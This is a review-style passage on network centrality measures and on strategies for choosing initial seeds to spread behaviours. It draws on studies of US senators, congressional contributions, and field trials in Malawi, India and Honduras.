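*Zoo of Centralities* (2025), a catalogue of node measures, defines linear threshold centrality as the share of the network that adopts when a node and all its neighbours are the seeds. Including the neighbours helps because a single seed often converts nobody when thresholds are fixed.

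Under the strict-majority rule, an outer node's score is 3/6 and a bridge node's is 4/6. This reverses the Banzhaf ranking, even though both scores use the same thresholds. The bridge node scores higher only because it starts with four seeds and the outer node with three; neither cascade spreads any further. The measure therefore gives people with many links an advantage before any influence spreads. It suits a planner who can win over a person's whole circle of friends at once, but is a poor way to choose individual seeds when each one costs the same.

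Molinero and colleagues compared the Banzhaf index and some related scores with degree, closeness and betweenness on three small networks. One records which of 20 monkeys appeared together at a river. Fourteen of them form a connected group, and the quota was set at 14. When each monkey needed only one adopting companion in order to adopt, all 14 had the same Banzhaf index, because adoption by any one of them would spread to the rest. With higher thresholds, the monkey with the most companions (the highest degree) had the highest Banzhaf index, and also the highest closeness and betweenness.

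That monkey came last of the 14 on another score, which measures how much effort it takes to assemble a winning set that includes a given individual. In this test, a monkey's threshold was half its number of companions, rounded up. The best-connected monkey had 13 companions and so a threshold of 7, which made it hard to win over. Popular people may likewise be expensive for a planner who pays people according to how hard they are to persuade.

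The measures disagreed more on a network of 11 members of a student government in Slovenia, where influence could run one way and the thresholds depended partly on each member's position. The member with the highest betweenness had the lowest Banzhaf index, 0.005, while the member with the lowest betweenness was one of five who shared the highest index, 0.164. Advice passed through some members without making them essential to a majority.

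These results show what can happen, but they are weak evidence about real influence, because the researchers assumed the thresholds and nobody observed a cascade on any of the three networks. Computing the Banzhaf index directly requires checking every possible seed set, of which there are about a million for 20 monkeys and 67 million for the 26 people in the largest network.

### Central senators and most influential sets

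The most influential sets in a linear influence game depend on stable outcomes instead of cascades. Phillips and colleagues compared these sets with centrality measures, using votes on 722 bills in the US Senate from 2015 to 2019. They sorted the bills by subject into four overlapping groups: security and the armed forces (105 bills), economics and finance (263), energy and infrastructure (284), and public welfare (313). They used Honorio and Ortiz's method to estimate a separate influence network for each group. The data covered 103 senators, after the researchers merged most departing senators with their same-party successors.

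The networks differed a good deal by subject. Among the strongest links between the parties in the security network, 52 were positive and 37 were negative. In the economics network, four were positive and eight were negative. Degree centrality counts positive and negative links equally.

For each subject, the desired outcome was the stable outcome with the most "yes" votes. On security, the greedy method found sets of eight senators that left no other stable outcome. Each set contained four Republicans (Cotton, Lee, Enzi and Cochran) and four Democrats (Tester, Harris, Gillibrand and either Reed or Whitehouse). On energy, the sets had 11 members, five of them Republicans.

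Phillips and colleagues also list the ten most central senators on each of four measures. For each top ten, the table shows how many senators are Republicans and how many belong to a most influential set.

| Measure | Republicans: security | Republicans: economics | Republicans: energy | Republicans: welfare | In a most influential set: security | In a most influential set: energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
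| Degree | 7 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Closeness | 6 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Betweenness | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Eigenvector | 6 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 2 | 1 |

The centrality rankings overlap little with the most influential sets. They include one or two members of a given set, while ten senators drawn at random would include about one on average. The main exception is Lee of Utah, who ranks first on all four centrality measures in the security network and belongs to the most influential sets there.

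Phillips and colleagues focus mainly on the balance between the parties. Their sets were always split almost evenly, while most of the centrality rankings favoured Republicans, who made up just over half of the senators. They conclude that the centrality measures do not account for the need for support from both sides. Eigenvector centrality shows the clearest contrast, with only Republicans in its top ten on both economics and welfare. It gives higher scores to people with links to well-connected people, so its top ranks can come mostly from one tightly linked group. Betweenness gives fairly balanced lists on all four subjects.

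Comparing names is a limited test, however, because many different sets can be most influential for the same outcome. In the six-node example, {1, 6} and {3, 4} are both most influential, though they have no members in common. The ten most central senators might also leave only one stable outcome, even if few of them appear in the sets that the greedy method found. A direct test would fix their votes at "yes" and count the stable outcomes that remain.

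A fairer comparison would also choose the most central senators from each party separately. The six-node example needs one node from each triangle, and ranking the nodes within each triangle always gives a pair that works. Using party labels might make up for much of what the centrality measures lack, and it wouldn't require computing the millions of stable outcomes in three of the four networks.

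The estimated networks may also exaggerate the division between the parties. When a senator was absent or not yet in office, Phillips and colleagues filled in the average vote of the senator's party, which makes members of the same party look more alike than they were. Influence is also hard to separate from similarity in this comparison, because votes are the only evidence for the links.

### Campaign contributions

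*Influencing Connected Legislators* (Battaglini and Patacchini, 2018) tests centrality measures against the money that interest groups give to members of the US House of Representatives, which is data that does not come from an influence model. In the paper's own model, two groups with equal budgets offer members money for their votes, and members like to vote the way their friends do. Winning over one member therefore also helps to win over those who follow that member. In a large legislature, where a single vote is unlikely to decide the result, each group does best by giving more money to members with higher Katz-Bonacich centrality.

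Nobody has a full record of friendships in Congress, so Battaglini and Patacchini linked members who graduated from the same institution within eight years of each other. These links predate the members' time in Congress, so contributions cannot have caused them. The data contain 2,125 observations from five Congresses, covering 2005 to 2015. The researchers adjusted for party, seniority, committee posts, ideology, close elections and the institutions members attended.

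They then tested whether each centrality measure helped to predict contributions, first without the other measures and then with all five together.

| Measure | Without the others | All five together |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Betweenness | Slightly negative | Weakly positive |
| Closeness | Positive | No clear effect |
| Eigenvector | No clear effect | No clear effect |
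| Katz-Bonacich | Positive | Positive |

A member's ranking could differ sharply from one measure to another. Mike Oxley, who chaired the Committee on Financial Services, ranked tenth by Katz-Bonacich centrality in the first of the five Congresses but was outside the top 30 on the other four measures. Donna Christian-Christensen was in the top ten for degree, betweenness and closeness but outside the top 30 for Katz-Bonacich centrality.

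Part of the explanation is that Battaglini and Patacchini weighted the links by assuming that each member divides a fixed amount of attention among his or her contacts. In a separate group of ten members who are all linked to one another, each has nine links but receives only a ninth of each contact's attention. In a separate pair, each member has one link and receives all of the other's attention. All twelve members therefore have the same Katz-Bonacich centrality, although those in the group have degree nine and those in the pair have degree one.

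The estimated network effect was only about 0.035, so long walks added very little to the scores. Katz-Bonacich centrality in this test was therefore close to a count of direct contacts, weighted by how much attention each one gives the member. The comparison supports weighting links over simply counting them, but it provides little evidence about whether indirect influence matters.

Katz-Bonacich centrality also had an advantage because the researchers chose its discount to fit the same contributions that it was then used to predict, while the other measures had nothing to adjust. The measures also overlap a good deal. When all five were in the model, the uncertainty about closeness was five times as large as when it was tested without the others, so closeness may have an effect that the test could not detect.

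A rise of one standard deviation in Katz-Bonacich centrality was associated with a modest increase in contributions of about $16,000, roughly 2% of what the average member received. Shared-school links also predicted votes in Congress only weakly. With similar adjustments, two linked members voted the same way about one percentage point more often than two unlinked ones, while belonging to the same party raised agreement by 43 points.

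Contributions show which members interest groups choose to support, and these may not be the members who sway others. If the groups judge influence well, their spending is useful evidence about it. Testing whether they do would require seeing how a member's colleagues vote after something changes that member's position.

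## Field experiments on choosing whom to reach first

To test directly whether central people influence others, field experiments can randomly assign whole villages to different rules for choosing whom to reach first. If a behaviour then spreads further under one rule, the choice of people is probably the reason.

### Two farmers per village in Malawi

Malawi's agricultural extension agents often cover more than 30 villages each. They teach new methods to a few farmers and rely on them to teach the rest. Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2021), in *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?*, tested ways of choosing those farmers in 200 villages. In each village, agents trained two farmers in pit planting, which means sowing maize in shallow pits that hold water. Only 9 of 4,004 farmers had used the method the year before. It raised the trained farmers' yields by an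 estimated 44%.

The researchers asked households whom they consulted about farming and mapped each village's network from the answers. They then assigned 50 villages to each of four rules:

- **Agent's choice:** the extension agent picked two farmers as usual.
- **One-contact rule:** the researchers picked the pair with the largest simulated spread over four years if most farmers needed one informed contact.
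- **Two-contact rule:** they did the same, but assumed that most farmers needed two informed contacts.
- **Geographic rule:** they again assumed that most farmers needed two, but guessed the links from how close together households lived.

If one contact is enough to persuade a farmer, one well-connected farmer can inform the centre of the village, so the second farmer chosen is more useful at the edge. If farmers need two contacts, the two chosen should share many contacts. In the villages' networks, 18% of households had links to both farmers picked by the two-contact rule, compared with 6% for the one-contact rule.

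The table shows how many contacts the two farmers had on average, and the share of villages where the survey found at least one other farmer using pit planting in the third year.

| Rule | Contacts of the two farmers | Villages with another adopter |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's choice | 13.3 and 9.8 | 54% |
| One-contact | 16.6 and 6.7 | 73% |
| Two-contact | 17.5 and 13.4 | 85% |
| Geographic | 9.5 and 6.3 | 73% |

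Few farmers adopted pit planting under any rule. In the third year, about 11% of other farmers used it in the two-contact villages, compared with 7.5% where agents chose. That difference was not statistically significant, although a similar difference in the second year was. The survey covered only about 24 randomly chosen households per village, so it may have missed some early adopters.

The trained farmers adopted at the same rate under all four rules, so the two-contact rule did not just pick keener farmers. The two-contact rule clearly started adoption in more villages than the agents' choices did, but its lead over the one-contact rule could be due to chance.

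### One contact or two

In the six-node example, any pair of seeds converts the whole network if each node needs only one adopting neighbour. If every node needs two, as under the strict-majority rule, five of the 15 possible pairs convert nobody else, and the network never ends with more than four adopters. Poor seeds therefore fail to convert anyone else far more often when people need two adopting contacts, which researchers call complex contagion.

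Beaman and colleagues looked for this pattern in Malawi. They simulated both versions of the model on the village networks and compared the share of villages with any new adopter in the second year.

| Rule | Predicted if one contact is enough | Predicted if two are needed | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's choice | 85% | Under 50% | 42% |
| One-contact | 94% | Under 50% | 58% |
| Two-contact | 94% | 70% | 67% |
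| Geographic | 85% | Under 50% | 53% |

The observed shares are much closer to the predictions for two contacts. However, the one-contact simulations assume that a single informed contact always suffices. A model in which each contact only occasionally persuades a farmer could also leave many villages with no adopters. Beaman and colleagues reply that farmers talked about pit planting often enough for news to spread widely in such a model, but farmers can talk about a method without adopting it. Beaman and colleagues also accept that complex contagion is hard to distinguish from other reasons two central farmers might work better.

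They also compared individual farmers who had the same number of potential trainees among their contacts but differed in whether those contacts were trained. They could do this because they knew whom each of their rules would have picked in every village. The table shows the estimated effects in percentage points, relative to having no trained contact.

| Outcome | One trained contact | Two trained contacts |
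|---|---|---|
| Had heard of pit planting, year 1 | 0.2 | 8.4 |
| Knew how to do it, year 1 | 1.7 | 6.2 |
| Used it, year 2 | 1.2 | 3.9 |

A second contact also helps in the independent cascade model, but two contacts have at most twice the effect of one in that model. All three estimates for two contacts are more than double those for one, which favours complex contagion. But the estimates are imprecise, and for actual use of the method, the researchers could not rule out that one contact works as well as two.

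*Complex Contagion in Social Networks* (Lee, Lazer and Riedl, 2025) reports a more direct test, a country-scale marketing experiment that randomly exposed people to one or two friends whom the company had encouraged to share a mobile data coupon. The paper presents the results as causal evidence of complex contagion. Sharing a coupon is much simpler than learning a farming method, so the need for several contacts may not be limited to difficult skills.

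### Asking who spreads news well

Mapping a village's social network takes many interviews. In *Using Gossips to Spread Information* (2019), Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues instead tried asking a few villagers to name people who would be good at spreading news. Their first trial covered 213 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka. In each village, they told three or five households that anyone who made a free call to a certain number would win cash or a mobile phone. One person's prize did not reduce anyone else's, so nobody had a reason to keep the offer secret.

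Villages averaged 11.7 calls when the news started with nominated "gossips", 8.1 when it started with randomly chosen households, and 6.9 when it started with village elders. Some of the randomly chosen households included a gossip. After allowing for this, the researchers estimated that reaching at least one gossip added 7.4 calls.

The second trial was about childhood vaccination in 521 villages in Haryana, where coverage was low. In each village where the researchers sought nominations, they interviewed 17 random households and asked the six people with the most nominations to spread the word about monthly vaccination camps. These people received regular reminders by text and phone for a year.

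The average camp vaccinated about 23 children in villages with gossips and 18 in villages where the six were heads of randomly chosen households. The researchers report the increase as 27% in one comparison and 22% in their summary. In other villages, they asked people whom they trusted, or who was both trusted and good at spreading news. Results in the villages with these nominees fell between the other two, and for most vaccines they did not differ significantly from results in the villages with random households.

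Villagers can identify good spreaders even though they often don't know who is friends with whom. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that they only need to notice whom they hear about most often. In their model, each person's news passes from neighbour to neighbour with a fixed probability, and listeners count how often they hear about each person. The researchers prove that every listener's ranking eventually matches the ranking by diffusion centrality, which counts discounted walks up to a fixed length and so resembles Katz-Bonacich centrality.

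In 33 villages with detailed network data, nominees tended to have high diffusion centrality, even after adjusting for leadership, number of links and location. But centrality did not account for all of their success. When the researchers analyzed the phone trial using both diffusion centrality and nomination, the estimated benefit of reaching a nominee hardly fell, although it became less precise. Villagers may also know who is talkative or whom others listen to, which a map of links doesn't record. The network data may have contained errors that the villagers did not make.

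### Friends of random villagers in Honduras

Another inexpensive method asks random people to name a friend and reaches those friends first. People with many friends are more likely to be named, so the named friends have more links on average than the people who name them. In a star, every outer person names the hub. The advantage is small in the six-node example, where a random node has a 1/3 chance of being a bridge node and a random neighbour of a random node has a 4/9 chance.

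Kim, Hwong and colleagues (2015), in *Social network targeting to maximise population behaviour change*, compared this method with two others in 32 Honduran villages with 5,773 participants. They gave out tickets for multivitamins and for chlorine to purify water. For each product, they started with random people in nine villages, with the people named most often by others in nine, and with friends of random people in nine. Villagers redeemed about 55% of the chlorine tickets under every method. For multivitamins, the rate ranged from 61% to 74.3% and was highest when they started with friends of random people. Starting with the people named most often did no better than starting with random people.

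One explanation is that popular people tend to know one another, so seeding them reaches the same part of the village repeatedly. *The Influence “Paradox”* (Hsiao and Christakis, 2026), a re-analysis, proposes another. If a few people hold most of the links, the rest of the network has fewer tight groups in which people can hear from several adopters. Among the villages that started with the best-connected people, those with more concentrated links had lower chlorine use but slightly higher multivitamin use, the latter mainly because of one village.

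Hsiao and Christakis interpret the lower uptake of chlorine as a sign that people need more of their contacts to adopt it before they do. People may instead have disliked the taste or doubted that they needed it. With only nine villages per product, other differences between villages could also explain the pattern. In Hsiao and Christakis's simulations, where they could control these differences, seeding the ten best-connected people out of 100 eventually converted everyone in a random network, but only slightly more than half in a network with highly concentrated links.

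*Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments* (Airoldi and Christakis, 2024) describes a much larger trial, with 24,702 people in 176 Honduran villages. Health workers visited selected households every month for 22 months to give advice on pregnancy and child health. The researchers varied the share of households visited from none to all, with six levels in between. At each intermediate level, they chose random households in 11 villages and friends of random households in another 11.

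The researchers measured 117 kinds of knowledge, attitudes and practices in every household, visited or not. The programme had a clear direct effect on 33 of these outcomes and a clear effect on unvisited households for 18. Choosing friends reduced the number of households the programme had to visit to reach a given level of adoption, particularly when it visited a small or medium share of the village. Knowledge spread more easily than practices, and effects reached friends of friends. But most outcomes showed no clear evidence of spread, so choosing households better could not have helped much with those.

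### A few more random seeds

In these comparisons, each method usually had the same number of seeds. A planner could instead skip the network data and pay for more seeds. *Just a Few Seeds More* (Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi, 2025) shows that in the independent cascade model, random seeding with a few extra seeds can match or beat the best possible choice without the extras, unless even that choice reaches few people.

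In a large star network, where one hub is linked to everyone else, a few random seeds can spread a message almost as far as seeding the hub, because the hub's many links make it easy to reach through somebody else. If each contact passes on the message with probability 1/2, seeding the hub informs about half the network. A single random seed is almost certainly an outer person, who informs the hub only half the time, so the message reaches about a quarter of the network on average. With five random seeds, the hub hears the message with probability 31/32, and the spread is about 97% of what seeding the hub achieves.

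For larger networks, Akbarpour and colleagues draw in advance which links will carry the message, each with probability c. If the average person has d contacts and cd is above 1, these links connect a fixed share of a large random network into one group and leave the other groups tiny. When cd is 1.5, the large group contains about 58% of people, and five random seeds all miss it only about 1% of the time. Even a planner who knew which links would carry the message could add only a few tiny groups to what random seeds reach.

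If cd is 1 or less, no such group exists. Well-chosen seeds may then reach several times as many people as random ones, but both reach a negligible share of a large network.

The result also holds for random networks with a few very well-connected people, and for networks where messages travel only one way along each link. In the researchers' 2018 draft, simulations based on real village networks gave similar results for two other models. One describes how news of small loans spread in India, and the other describes how farmers in China learned about weather insurance. In the insurance model, a person's chance of hearing is proportional to the number of informed contacts, much as in the linear threshold model.

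| Model | Central seeds | People or households reached | Random seeds | People or households reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small loans | 5 | 165 | 8 | 159 |
| Small loans | 10 | 175 | 11 | 169 |
| Weather insurance | 2 | 12 | 4 | 13 |
| Weather insurance | 5 | 20 | 6 | 19 |

Adding three seeds to five, or two to two, may take a lot of work if each seed needs months of training. Information from random seeds also needs time to reach the centre of the network. If news of the small loans stopped spreading after one or two rounds, it took between 3 and 13 extra random seeds to match the central seeds.

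Akbarpour and colleagues warn that their result can fail when people need several adopting contacts before they adopt. Suppose a village has 200 people with ten randomly placed contacts each. Two random seeds have about 20 contacts between them, but on average only 0.5 villagers know both, so if everyone needs two adopting contacts, the message usually doesn't spread beyond the seeds. In a town of 2,000 people with ten contacts each, that average falls to 0.05. In either place, a planner with a map of the network can pick two seeds with several contacts in common. Random seeding can still work if enough people need only one adopting contact.

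The trials provide only indirect evidence on adding seeds. The Malawi trial had no villages with additional randomly chosen farmers. In Karnataka, villages with five seeds did not produce significantly more calls than villages with three, so the result does not support adding seeds there. Banerjee and colleagues argue that their setting does not meet the conditions for random seeding, because news may not keep circulating for long and people may need to hear it more than once. But even the gossips produced only about 12 calls in villages of nearly 200 households, which fits the case where choosing seeds well makes a large relative difference to a small total. The Honduran trial comes closest to a direct comparison because it varied both the number of households and the way of choosing them, and its results favoured choosing friends.

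### The cost and errors of network data

Akbarpour and colleagues cite an estimate that surveying the networks of 120 Indian villages would cost about $190,000, or nearly $1,600 per village, and take more than eight months. If adding a seed takes only a phone call, the money would be better spent on more seeds, but a survey may be worth the expense if each extra seed requires 22 months of home visits.

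Shorter surveys can provide much of the benefit. In simulations on the Malawian networks, Beaman and colleagues had an agent ask a few random farmers whom they talk to about farming, then use the answers to find well-connected people. Two interviews produced 73% of the adoption that the best pair of farmers would achieve, and about seven produced 84% to 90% of the gain from targeting. Guessing links from location also saved money, but it picked farmers with few contacts. These farmers also tended to be poorer, because many households live on their land and those with many close neighbours have small plots.

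Eckles, Esfandiari and colleagues (2019), in *Seeding with Costly Network Information*, study how to choose seeds after asking about only part of the network. Their methods, designed for the independent cascade model, let a planner compare the value of asking more questions with the value of adding more seeds. The method in Sadler's *Seeding a Simple Contagion* (2025) needs only broad categories of people. It estimates how many others an average seed in each category would reach, then seeds the category with the highest estimate. For cases where people adopt only after a certain fraction of their contacts have, *Influence maximization under limited network information* proposes asking random people about their contacts and seeding the contacts with the most links.

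Even a full survey misses some links. In Malawi, more than 80% of households in every village took part, and the researchers counted a link if either side reported it. If 20% of households are missing at random and the rest name all their contacts, this rule loses the 4% of links that join two missing households. Requiring both sides to report a link would lose 36%. Real surveys lose more because people forget contacts and those who don't take part are rarely a random group. In Airoldi and Christakis's trial, 65% of non-participants were men, compared with 42% of participants, so links between men were probably the most likely to be missing.

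The harm from a missing link depends on how many contacts people need. Suppose a survey of the six-node network misses the link between nodes 3 and 4, and the planner has two seeds. If one contact is enough, the planner puts one seed in each triangle and converts everyone, as any choice of seeds would. If each node needs two, the planner puts both seeds in the same triangle and converts three nodes, while a planner with the correct map could convert four.

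The programme itself can also make a correct map out of date. Derksen and Souza (2025), in *Who Knows?*, gave a fifth of the students at Malawian boarding schools exclusive access to an online source of information. By the end of the experiment, these students had more connections than the others, because students formed and kept links with people who had useful information. A seed on the edge of the network during the survey may therefore become central once others learn what she knows.
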